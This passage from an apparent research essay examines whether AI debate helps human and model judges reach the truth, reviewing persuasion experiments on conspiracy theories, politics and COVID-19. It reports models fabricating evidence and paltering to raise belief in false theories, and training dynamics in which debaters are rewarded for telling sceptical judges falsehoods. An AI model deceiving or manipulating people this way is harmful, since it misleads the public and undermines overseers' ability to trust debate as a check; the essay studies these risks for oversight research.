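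It also matters whether debaters mislead mainly by leaving facts out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six true facts about a decision, three for and three against, and asked for a short summary. They used 160 invented scenarios, 20 of them about public policy. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment.

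Across 12 model set-ups, the goal hardly changed which facts appeared, so an opponent would have found very few missing facts to supply. Instead, favourable facts tended to come earlier, and more statements had wording that suited the goal, a net increase of about 15 to 30 in every hundred. For example, calling a cost "just $8,900" keeps the figure accurate but makes it seem small.

However, a summary can easily include six facts. A debater who has only a few hundred words to discuss 60 studies of the minimum wage has to leave most of them out, so the choice of what to include should matter more in such a debate than it did in these summaries.

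### What an opponent can repair in a political debate

Suppose Alice argues that a higher minimum wage caused no job losses. She accurately cites five studies, all from cities with fast-growing economies. Bob can cite studies from poorer areas and explain that growth may have hidden job losses in those cities. He has a strong incentive to do so because her omission hurts his side.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives a mathematical example of this incentive, in which two politicians compete for votes. One of them would prefer to reveal nothing if nobody else could inform the voters, but competition brings the information out. Some voters end up worse off because the information helps elect a politician they like less, though they still know more than they would have learned from one politician alone.

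Supplying facts is a weaker defence against slanted wording. Bob can object if Alice calls the policy a "living wage", but his own term, perhaps "wage controls", is slanted too, and the judge has no neutral standard for choosing between them. AI judges may be sensitive to such wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political questions whose premises favoured one side or the other. The answers of one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, differed by an average of 1.26 points on a five-point scale depending on which side the premise favoured. The test involved no debate, and an opponent might have reduced the difference.

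Bob also can't correct Alice's emphasis by adding facts when all the facts are already known. In the necklace story, the heel marks deserved more weight than the pockets because they pointed to the person who took the necklace. In a dispute about wages, Alice may dwell on a cleaner who can now pay her rent and Bob on a café owner who had to close, and both stories may be true. The judge can ask how common each case is, which is a question of fact, but the answer won't settle how much each person's gain or loss should count.

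Political debates also give Alice many latent objectives to choose from. She can argue correctly about the number of jobs while drawing her examples from restaurants whose owners made large profits. The judge may then decide that the owners could have afforded the higher wage, without hearing any argument about it. Designers could reward Bob for exposing irrelevant hints as well as false claims, but somebody would first have to decide which hints are irrelevant. The two sides may disagree about whether the owners' profits are a distraction from the question about jobs or the reason it matters.

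## Are true political claims easier to argue for than false ones?

If the truth is easier to argue for, it might help a persuader even when nobody argues back. In many experiments, a single AI system talks to a person about politics or a conspiracy theory, with no opponent. The results bear on three questions that people often confuse: whether facts change minds at all, whether true facts change more minds than invented ones, and whether the side with the right answer persuades more people.

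### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most hopeful result comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their particular reasons, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the estimate at about 20%.

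According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. The experiment therefore shows that many people will give up a false belief when they hear good evidence against it. It can't show that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, because nobody tested how well the same model could argue for the theories.

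Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) looked for the cause of the effect by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect survived when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. It also survived when they presented the exchange as a debate, although the participant still faced the AI alone.

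Telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. The model still said that the theory was false, so its opinion alone was much less effective than its arguments. Facts therefore do change people's minds, even on subjects where people are thought not to respond to them.

### Talking people into them

To find out whether the truth has an advantage, researchers also have to measure how well AI systems argue for conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The researchers accepted only people whose initial confidence was between 25 and 75, because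 firm believers and firm sceptics have many psychological differences that could distort the comparison. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the system arguing against a theory was nearly always right.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the false side's lead, −1.0 to 4.0). The standard version of GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions.

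One participant thought it 49% likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the theory with fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
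| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Apart from the third row, the false side did slightly better in some cases and the true side in others. The models that invented the most claims also didn't do best. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, and its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of lying.

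In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments of the AI that misled them as stronger and more informative than those of the AI that told them the truth. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them.

In the first experiment, arguing for the truth produced more large changes in belief, an advantage that the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory produced small shifts more often. Large shifts are useful for freeing people from a false belief, but they matter less in a debate, where the verdict depends only on which side of 50 the judge ends up on and a small shift is enough to tip an undecided judge.

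Arguing for the truth also had more effect on what participants were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after participants heard the case against it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than nine points, and the rise could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, a judge who had to publish a verdict might be harder to mislead, but participants in this experiment gave no verdicts and published nothing.

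### Telling the model to use only true claims

The third row of the table comes from an experiment with 818 people, in which the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate arguments. This instruction made little difference to the effect of arguing against the theories, but it cut the effect of arguing for them by about two-thirds. This looks like a clear advantage for the truth. The obvious explanation is that a false theory has fewer good facts in its favour, so a model that can't invent facts has fewer arguments for it.

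Part of the gap, however, arose because the model didn't really argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one. In these conversations, it often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, the true side's lead shrank from over six points to about three, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.1.

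In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%, even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points overall.

A model's refusal to defend false answers is a useful safeguard for the public, but it isn't evidence that those answers are hard to defend. The argument for debate concerns a dishonest debater who is trying to win, and if the model won't defend the false answer, the truth wins by default. Training that rewards debaters for winning might also weaken the safeguard, much as critics in the Google DeepMind experiments gradually stopped following their instructions to confirm correct solutions.

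A persuader told to be accurate can also mislead with true statements, which researchers call paltering. In each of the first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate. Arguing for a theory still raised belief in it, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. As with the posts about the Sydney siege, checking each claim separately doesn't show whether the claims together support the conclusion.

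### More claims, whether or not they are true

Conspiracy theories are an extreme case. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied ordinary political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 19 AI models talk to 76,977 British adults on 707 issues, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants said how far they agreed with a position before and after a model argued for it, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had such a conversation.

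Models were again most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling them to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than this basic instruction. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with an opinion shift about 0.3 points larger.

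Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether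 fabrication helps a model persuade.

One of the methods resembles training against a judge without an opponent. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was small, but the method applied only a little selection, and training that adjusts the model itself over many rounds could have a larger effect.

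*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters and the AI models held separate text conversations with members of the public about British policy, rather than arguing with each other. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further.

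The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

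Accuracy seems to have mattered much less. Across the AI and human groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so they can't rule out a modest benefit from accuracy, but any benefit was too weak to show up in their data.

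Listeners also fail to spot falsehoods outside politics. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI adviser argued for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. It was more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if people were already very confident in their own answer. People learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, which is rare for political questions, it still persuaded them 48% of the time.

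In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections, but it wouldn't protect a debate judge, who gives a verdict straight after reading the arguments.

### Uneven accuracy between the political sides

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Talking to the models changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. Facts and evidence, for example about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality, according to Nature Asia (2025).

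In all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know", spreading inaccuracies unevenly even when the models are told to be truthful.

The truth's advantage in debate depends on the debaters being equally skilled. Using the same model for both may not ensure this, because the model may produce more good arguments for one side. If its training data contain better evidence for one political position, the debater defending that position will be stronger whether or not its answer to a particular question is correct.

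The size of these effects is also in dispute. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people, covering immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. That experiment compared the chatbot and the video directly, while Lin and colleagues compared their results with the usual effects of adverts.

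The experiments on elections and British policy can't show whether the correct side wins, because they have no way to establish which conclusions are correct. Fact-checkers can say whether a claim about a candidate's record is accurate, but not which candidate deserves to win. Among these political studies, only those on conspiracy theories compare a mostly true side with a mostly false one. In those studies, the true side had no consistent advantage unless the model was required to be accurate or refused to mislead.

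### What an equally able opponent might change

Defenders of debate can accept all of this, because their case depends on what happens when someone tries to refute a lie, and nobody tries to do that in these experiments.

Two persuaders who are equally effective with separate audiences may not tie in a debate, where each can refute the other. Suppose Alice has ten facts that seem to support a false answer about the minimum wage, and she invents 20 more claims. Bob has 30 facts that support the right answer. If every claim moves listeners by 0.3 points, whether or not it's true, Alice and Bob will each move a separate audience by nine points. But if they address the same audience and Bob exposes all 20 inventions, Alice's remaining facts are worth only three points against Bob's nine. The truth wins even though listeners can't tell facts from inventions on their own. Real claims probably don't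 add up so neatly.

In the conspiracy experiments, after the AI had argued for a theory, a fresh copy of GPT-4o read the conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemical spraying ended up at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the first conversation lasted.

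This is encouraging, but the contest wasn't equal. Before the rebuttal, participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. The second model had also seen the first one's secret instructions, and the first model couldn't reply. In a debate, Alice would defend her made-up claims and accuse Bob of making things up. A judge who can't tell which claims are false may not be able to tell which accusations are fair. Bob's advantage therefore depends on something the judge can check, such as the table in a study that Alice has misreported.

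Bob also needs enough room to reply. If Alice can make 37 claims in a conversation, Bob can't answer all of them in a few short turns, and the ones he doesn't answer may still impress a judge. Limits on length would reduce the number of claims Alice can make, but also the space Bob has to answer them.

Another tactic is to attack the speaker. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages suggesting to people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive, even though the model had instructions to be truthful. Such an attack works as well against an honest debater as against a dishonest one. If both debaters are copies of the same model, though, an accusation that the model is biased applies to both.

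Some evidence from outside politics suggests that having an opponent in the discussion helps people judge accurately. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on science and technology, people who saw a debate became more accurate, while people who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% correct to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

No published study seems to have added an equally able AI opponent to these political conversations and measured what people believed afterwards. The experiments that come closest each lack part of the design:

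- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers AI debates about COVID-19 with human judges, but not the policies, candidates or conspiracy theories in the persuasion experiments.
- *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* covers opposing debaters on subjective questions, with a language model as the judge.
- *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) covers political arguments between AI agents, but measures how the agents' own attitudes change.

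The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with the conspiracy design. Some participants would hear only the case for their theory, some only the case against it, and the rest would hear both sides argue and reply. In the first experiment, the case for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and the case against lowered it by 12.1. If these effects added up, hearing both sides would raise belief by about 1.5 points. A clear fall instead would suggest that refutation gives the truth an advantage it lacks when each side speaks alone. But fact-checkers can mostly reject these theories, which makes them an easier test than the effect of minimum wages on employment.

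## Can debate correct a judge who starts on the wrong side?

The people in the conspiracy experiments were undecided, so a modest shift could move them across the midpoint. A judge who starts out firmly believing the wrong side would need a larger shift to cross it.

Suppose a region raised its minimum wage and lost no jobs as a result. Two judges hear the same debate about whether the rise cost jobs. One starts out 90% sure that it didn't, while the other gives that a 10% chance. Both think the debate favours the truth by 4 to 1, meaning it was four times as likely to go this way if the rise cost no jobs as if it cost some.

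Under Bayes' rule, each judge multiplies their starting odds by four. The first judge goes from 9:1 to 36:1, or 97%. The sceptic goes from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. The sceptic has given the evidence its full weight and still votes for the falsehood. The evidence would have had to multiply the odds by more than nine to change that vote.

If half of all judges resemble the first and half the second, the debate raises their average belief in the truth from 50% to 64% without changing any verdicts. An experimenter who counted only verdicts would conclude that the debate had no effect.

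The effect on training is worse. Because the verdict sets the reward, a debater who faces the sceptic wins by defending the false answer, despite the better evidence for the true one. Over many debates, this trains the model to tell sceptics what they already believe. A second debate with new, independent evidence of the same strength would raise the sceptic's confidence in the true answer to 64%, but hearing the same evidence again shouldn't change anyone's confidence.

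### A judge who distrusts the sources

The sceptic in this example at least accepts the evidence. Suppose instead that the truthful debater relies on a government survey, and the judges disagree about how much to trust it.

| Judge | Belief in the truth before | How the judge reads the survey | Belief in the truth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer who trusts the government | 90% | 4 to 1 for the truth | 97% |
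| Sceptic who trusts the government | 10% | 4 to 1 for the truth | 31% |
| Sceptic who thinks it would publish the same figures whatever happened | 10% | No evidence either way | 10% |
| Sceptic who suspects a cover-up | 10% | 2 to 1 against the truth | 5% |

The last judge thinks that a government with job losses to hide would publish reassuring figures 80% of the time, while one with nothing to hide would publish them only 40% of the time. For this judge, reassuring figures are therefore evidence of job losses. All four judges follow Bayes' rule, but the same survey increases the disagreement between the first and the last.

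A judge's trust in a source also depends on whether its report fits what the judge already believes. Suppose one judge is 90% sure that there were no job losses, and another thinks there is only a 10% chance of that. Both think there is a 50% chance that a survey on the question is reliable. A reliable survey is right 80% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. If the survey reports no job losses, the first judge raises the chance that it is reliable to 60%, while the second lowers it to 34%. If there were in fact no job losses, the truthful debater's source has become less credible to the judge who started on the wrong side.

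A debater can sometimes avoid this problem by citing a source that would have preferred the opposite finding. If an employers' association that campaigned against the wage rise found no job losses, a sceptic would have trouble dismissing the finding as propaganda. But such a source may not exist, and the opponent can search for equally surprising admissions that support the other side.

### Debates about COVID-19

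In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people with opposing views about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that people had made the virus and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued over three rounds that the claim was true, and another argued that it was false. Both could cite accurate and misleading web pages. The judge could question them but couldn't see the journal articles. In the comparison sessions, GPT-4o acted as a consultant.

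| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. The main text gives p = 0.2 for the sceptical judges, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. With about 220 sessions of each kind, 4.7 points is roughly one standard error, which is consistent only with the main text, so the difference for sceptical judges could easily be due to chance.

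Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so these differences don't show that debate mainly helps people who already have mainstream views. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges.

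Rahman and colleagues also found similar shifts in confidence, which moved towards the truth by 14.6 points among sceptical judges and 15.3 among mainstream ones. These results show no sign that the sceptics treated good evidence as proof of a cover-up.

However, the sceptical judges were already right 62% of the time before the debates, so as a group they did not start on the wrong side. Believing that masks don't work is little help in judging whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. Judges who got the particular claim wrong before the debate, whatever their outlook, are a better test of what debate does for people who are wrong.

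| Confidence before the debate | Wrong judges who switched to the truth | Right judges who switched to the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| 40 to 70 | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Above 70 | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Two-thirds of the judges who were confident and wrong still voted for the false answer, much like the sceptic who ended at 31%.

A single consultant arguing for the truth corrected mistaken judges more often than debate did, changing their answer 74.7% of the time. But when the consultant argued for a falsehood, judges who had started with the correct answer gave it up about half the time. An opponent in a debate makes it harder to persuade the judge of the truth as well as of a falsehood. In these sessions, debate's clearest advantage over consultancy was that it protected judges who were already right.

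Debate's lead over consultancy may also be partly due to more careful and more practised judges. The judges did their consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. This doesn't affect the before-and-after comparison within the debates, though some of the gain there might have come from spending eleven minutes thinking about a claim.

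GPT-4o also judged the debates while playing the part of each human judge, based on that person's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, it judged 77.3% of debates correctly, or 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona too. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

Using GPT-4o with a persona as a stand-in for sceptical people would be risky. After debates, it agreed with the person the persona was based on 66.1% of the time when given the persona and 67.9% of the time without it. The personas made the model more accurate but didn't make its judgements closer to those of the people they described.

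The researchers tested claims about climate change only with model judges. Debate gave steadier results than consultancy, where a wrong adviser sharply reduced accuracy. But GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the truthful debater spoke first. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so few debates had a debater arguing that a false claim was true. Nobody has yet run the climate debates with people who doubt climate science.

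### People with mistaken ideas about science

In experiments published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues sorted people by whether they held a false belief about the topic itself. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that someone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound, or that no one has. They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and gave up.

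The participants next read a debate on the narrower question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In one debate, the truthful side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. After reading the debate, the participants answered the narrower question again.

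| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the truth | Switched to the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

People with a false general belief improved the most, with accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the 36 who began with the wrong specific answer, 13 (36%) corrected it, which is close to the figure for confidently wrong judges in the COVID-19 debates. The group as a whole still favoured falsehood, with a truth advantage of about −11 percentage points, so a model trained on their verdicts would have learned to lie.

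The overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is also hard to interpret, because the debate group began below chance. If those 92 people had guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. Their final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance, or than the 48.8% accuracy of people who had a single adviser.

The pattern of switching is stronger evidence. If judges had simply guessed again at random, equal shares of those who started right and those who started wrong would have changed their answers. After debate, 35% of the judges who started wrong switched, but only 11% of those who started right did. After consultancy, the shares were 41% and 44%. Two other groups, who judged a debate before they joined panels, started at 52.0% and 50.5% and gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. Neither gain was significant by itself, but both suggest that debate helped for reasons other than the low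 starting point.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate could correct the general belief as well as the specific answer. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. The confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so the correction may have carried over, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

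None of these people had much reason to resist correction. The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, including mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers, and people's average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. Someone who has never heard of Concorde can accept that a successful supersonic airliner existed without giving up a political loyalty.

### Language models told to believe something false

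Carro and colleagues used language models as judges. The models were familiar with nearly all the topics, so the researchers used instructions to give some copies false beliefs and, for comparison, others true beliefs. Eight models judged debates this way.

| Judge model | Accuracy with a true belief | Accuracy with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
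| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

Of the eight judges given a false belief, three became less accurate after a debate and five became more accurate, though none of the five came close to 50%. GPT-5.2, one of the three, moved towards whichever belief it had been given, so the same debates widened the gap between its two versions.

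These models may have been following instructions instead of resisting evidence. They had been instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that knows about Concorde could reasonably take this as a request to keep playing someone who doesn't. The COVID-19 personas also came from instructions, yet they made GPT-4o more accurate, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers give the model its belief.

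Even when the models had no assigned belief, debate helped some and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The order of the arguments affected some of the small models far more. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when it read the true side first and 42.4% when it read the false side first.

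Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. This would explain why debate worked so well with hidden stories, where judges began with no opinion. Prior beliefs may matter even more on subjective questions, where *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that they played a significant role in a model judge's decisions.

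### Do people harden their views when they hear the other side?

Psychologists began studying this problem long before AI debate. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 undergraduates two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one that seemed to show it did and one that seemed to show it didn't. Half the students supported capital punishment and half opposed it.

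Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and its methods sounder. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept welcome evidence easily and examine unwelcome evidence critically. The students also reported that their beliefs had moved further toward the side they already held. Lord and colleagues concluded that showing the same mixed evidence to opposing groups can push them further apart.

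That would be a serious problem for debate, which always presents mixed evidence. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how the bias works and found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for objections to them and then rated them as weaker.

A debate could counteract this by raising objections the judge doesn't think of. If the sceptic accepts Alice's false argument too quickly, Bob can point out what is wrong with it. But Bob's objection is unwelcome too, so the judge will examine it more harshly than the claim it refutes.

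Choosing experts as judges may not solve the problem. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) found that advanced science students and practising scientists also rated research more highly when it agreed with their beliefs. Some of this is reasonable. As in the survey example, a surprising result is more likely to come from an unreliable source. A judge with good reasons for a belief should therefore be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it, but a judge with bad reasons will be just as suspicious.

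People's prior beliefs can affect how they rate an argument more than its quality does. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) found this by measuring people's beliefs about eight claims and then having them rate arguments about those claims. FORRT's entry on the paper, in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication, led by Deans-Browne. People in that replication also rated appeals to authority as worse than inconsistent arguments, which is discouraging for a debater who has to rely on expert sources.

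Suppose a judge scores arguments out of ten. A weak argument that the judge disagrees with gets 4, good reasoning adds one point, and agreement adds two. The judge then gives 6 to a weak argument for a falsehood they already believe and 5 to a good argument for the truth, so the truthful side loses even though its better reasoning raised its score.

People can find an unwelcome argument weak and still move towards it. A sceptic who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and treats 4-to-1 evidence for it as if it were 1.5 to 1, still moves to 14%. The evidence that people harden their views is much weaker than the evidence that they judge arguments unevenly.

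Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies. They also found polarisation on capital punishment, but they measured it, as in the 1979 study, by asking people how their attitudes had changed, which is less reliable than comparing their answers before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes genuine polarisation as "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. It distinguishes between people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who began neutral and merely formed an opinion.

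Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three survey experiments comparing how supporters and opponents of a policy responded to evidence. Both groups tended to move in the direction of the evidence, and unwelcome evidence didn't strengthen the belief it contradicted. The COVID-19 debates fit this result, since sceptical and mainstream judges moved towards the truth by almost the same amount. Most sceptics therefore seem more like the judge who went from 10% to 31% than the one who suspected a cover-up. But when both groups move equally, the gap between them remains, and one may still be on the wrong side.

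Researchers have also tried to reduce the bias directly. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Shi, Liu and others used language models to stage debates between several personas on controversial issues. Reading these debates changed people's beliefs no more than reading search results presented in the usual way, but it gave some protection to people strongly prone to confirmation bias, the preference for information that supports what one already believes.

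A judge may also pick up a false belief from the AI system being supervised. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and let them discuss difficult questions with it. The model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Debate designers can avoid part of this problem by not telling judges which answer the model prefers.

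### Rewarding the change in belief

Debate can still reward the truth in training when some judges start on the wrong side. Among confident judges in the COVID-19 debates, a third of those who started out wrong switched to the truth, and 13% of those who started out right switched away from it. If all judges behaved this way, the truthful debater would win about 55% of the time when 60% of judges start out wrong, but only 39% of the time when 90% do. Training would reward the falsehood once more than about 69% of judges started out wrong, and that threshold could be lower if debaters adapt to their judges.

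One possible remedy is to reward debaters for how far they move the judge instead of for winning the verdict. The judge would state a probability before and after the debate, and each debater would gain or lose according to the change in the odds. In the opening example, the truthful debater multiplied both judges' odds by four, so would earn the same reward from each. The COVID-19 judges also shifted by similar amounts whatever their outlook, so this reward would have favoured the truth with both groups. None of these experiments used this reward to train a model.

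The remedy can reward the wrong debater when the judge's prior belief is right. A judge who gives a fraudulent cancer cure a 1% chance of working might raise that to 5% after a slick presentation. The judge would still reject the cure, but the debater who promoted it would get the reward. The remedy also doesn't help with a judge who suspects a cover-up. When the truthful debater cites the government survey, that judge's belief in the truth falls from 10% to 5%, and the other debater gets the reward.

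## What happens when all the judges lean the same way?

A single judge with a firm belief can rule against a truthful debater who deserved to win. Adding more judges and counting their votes helps only if they make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

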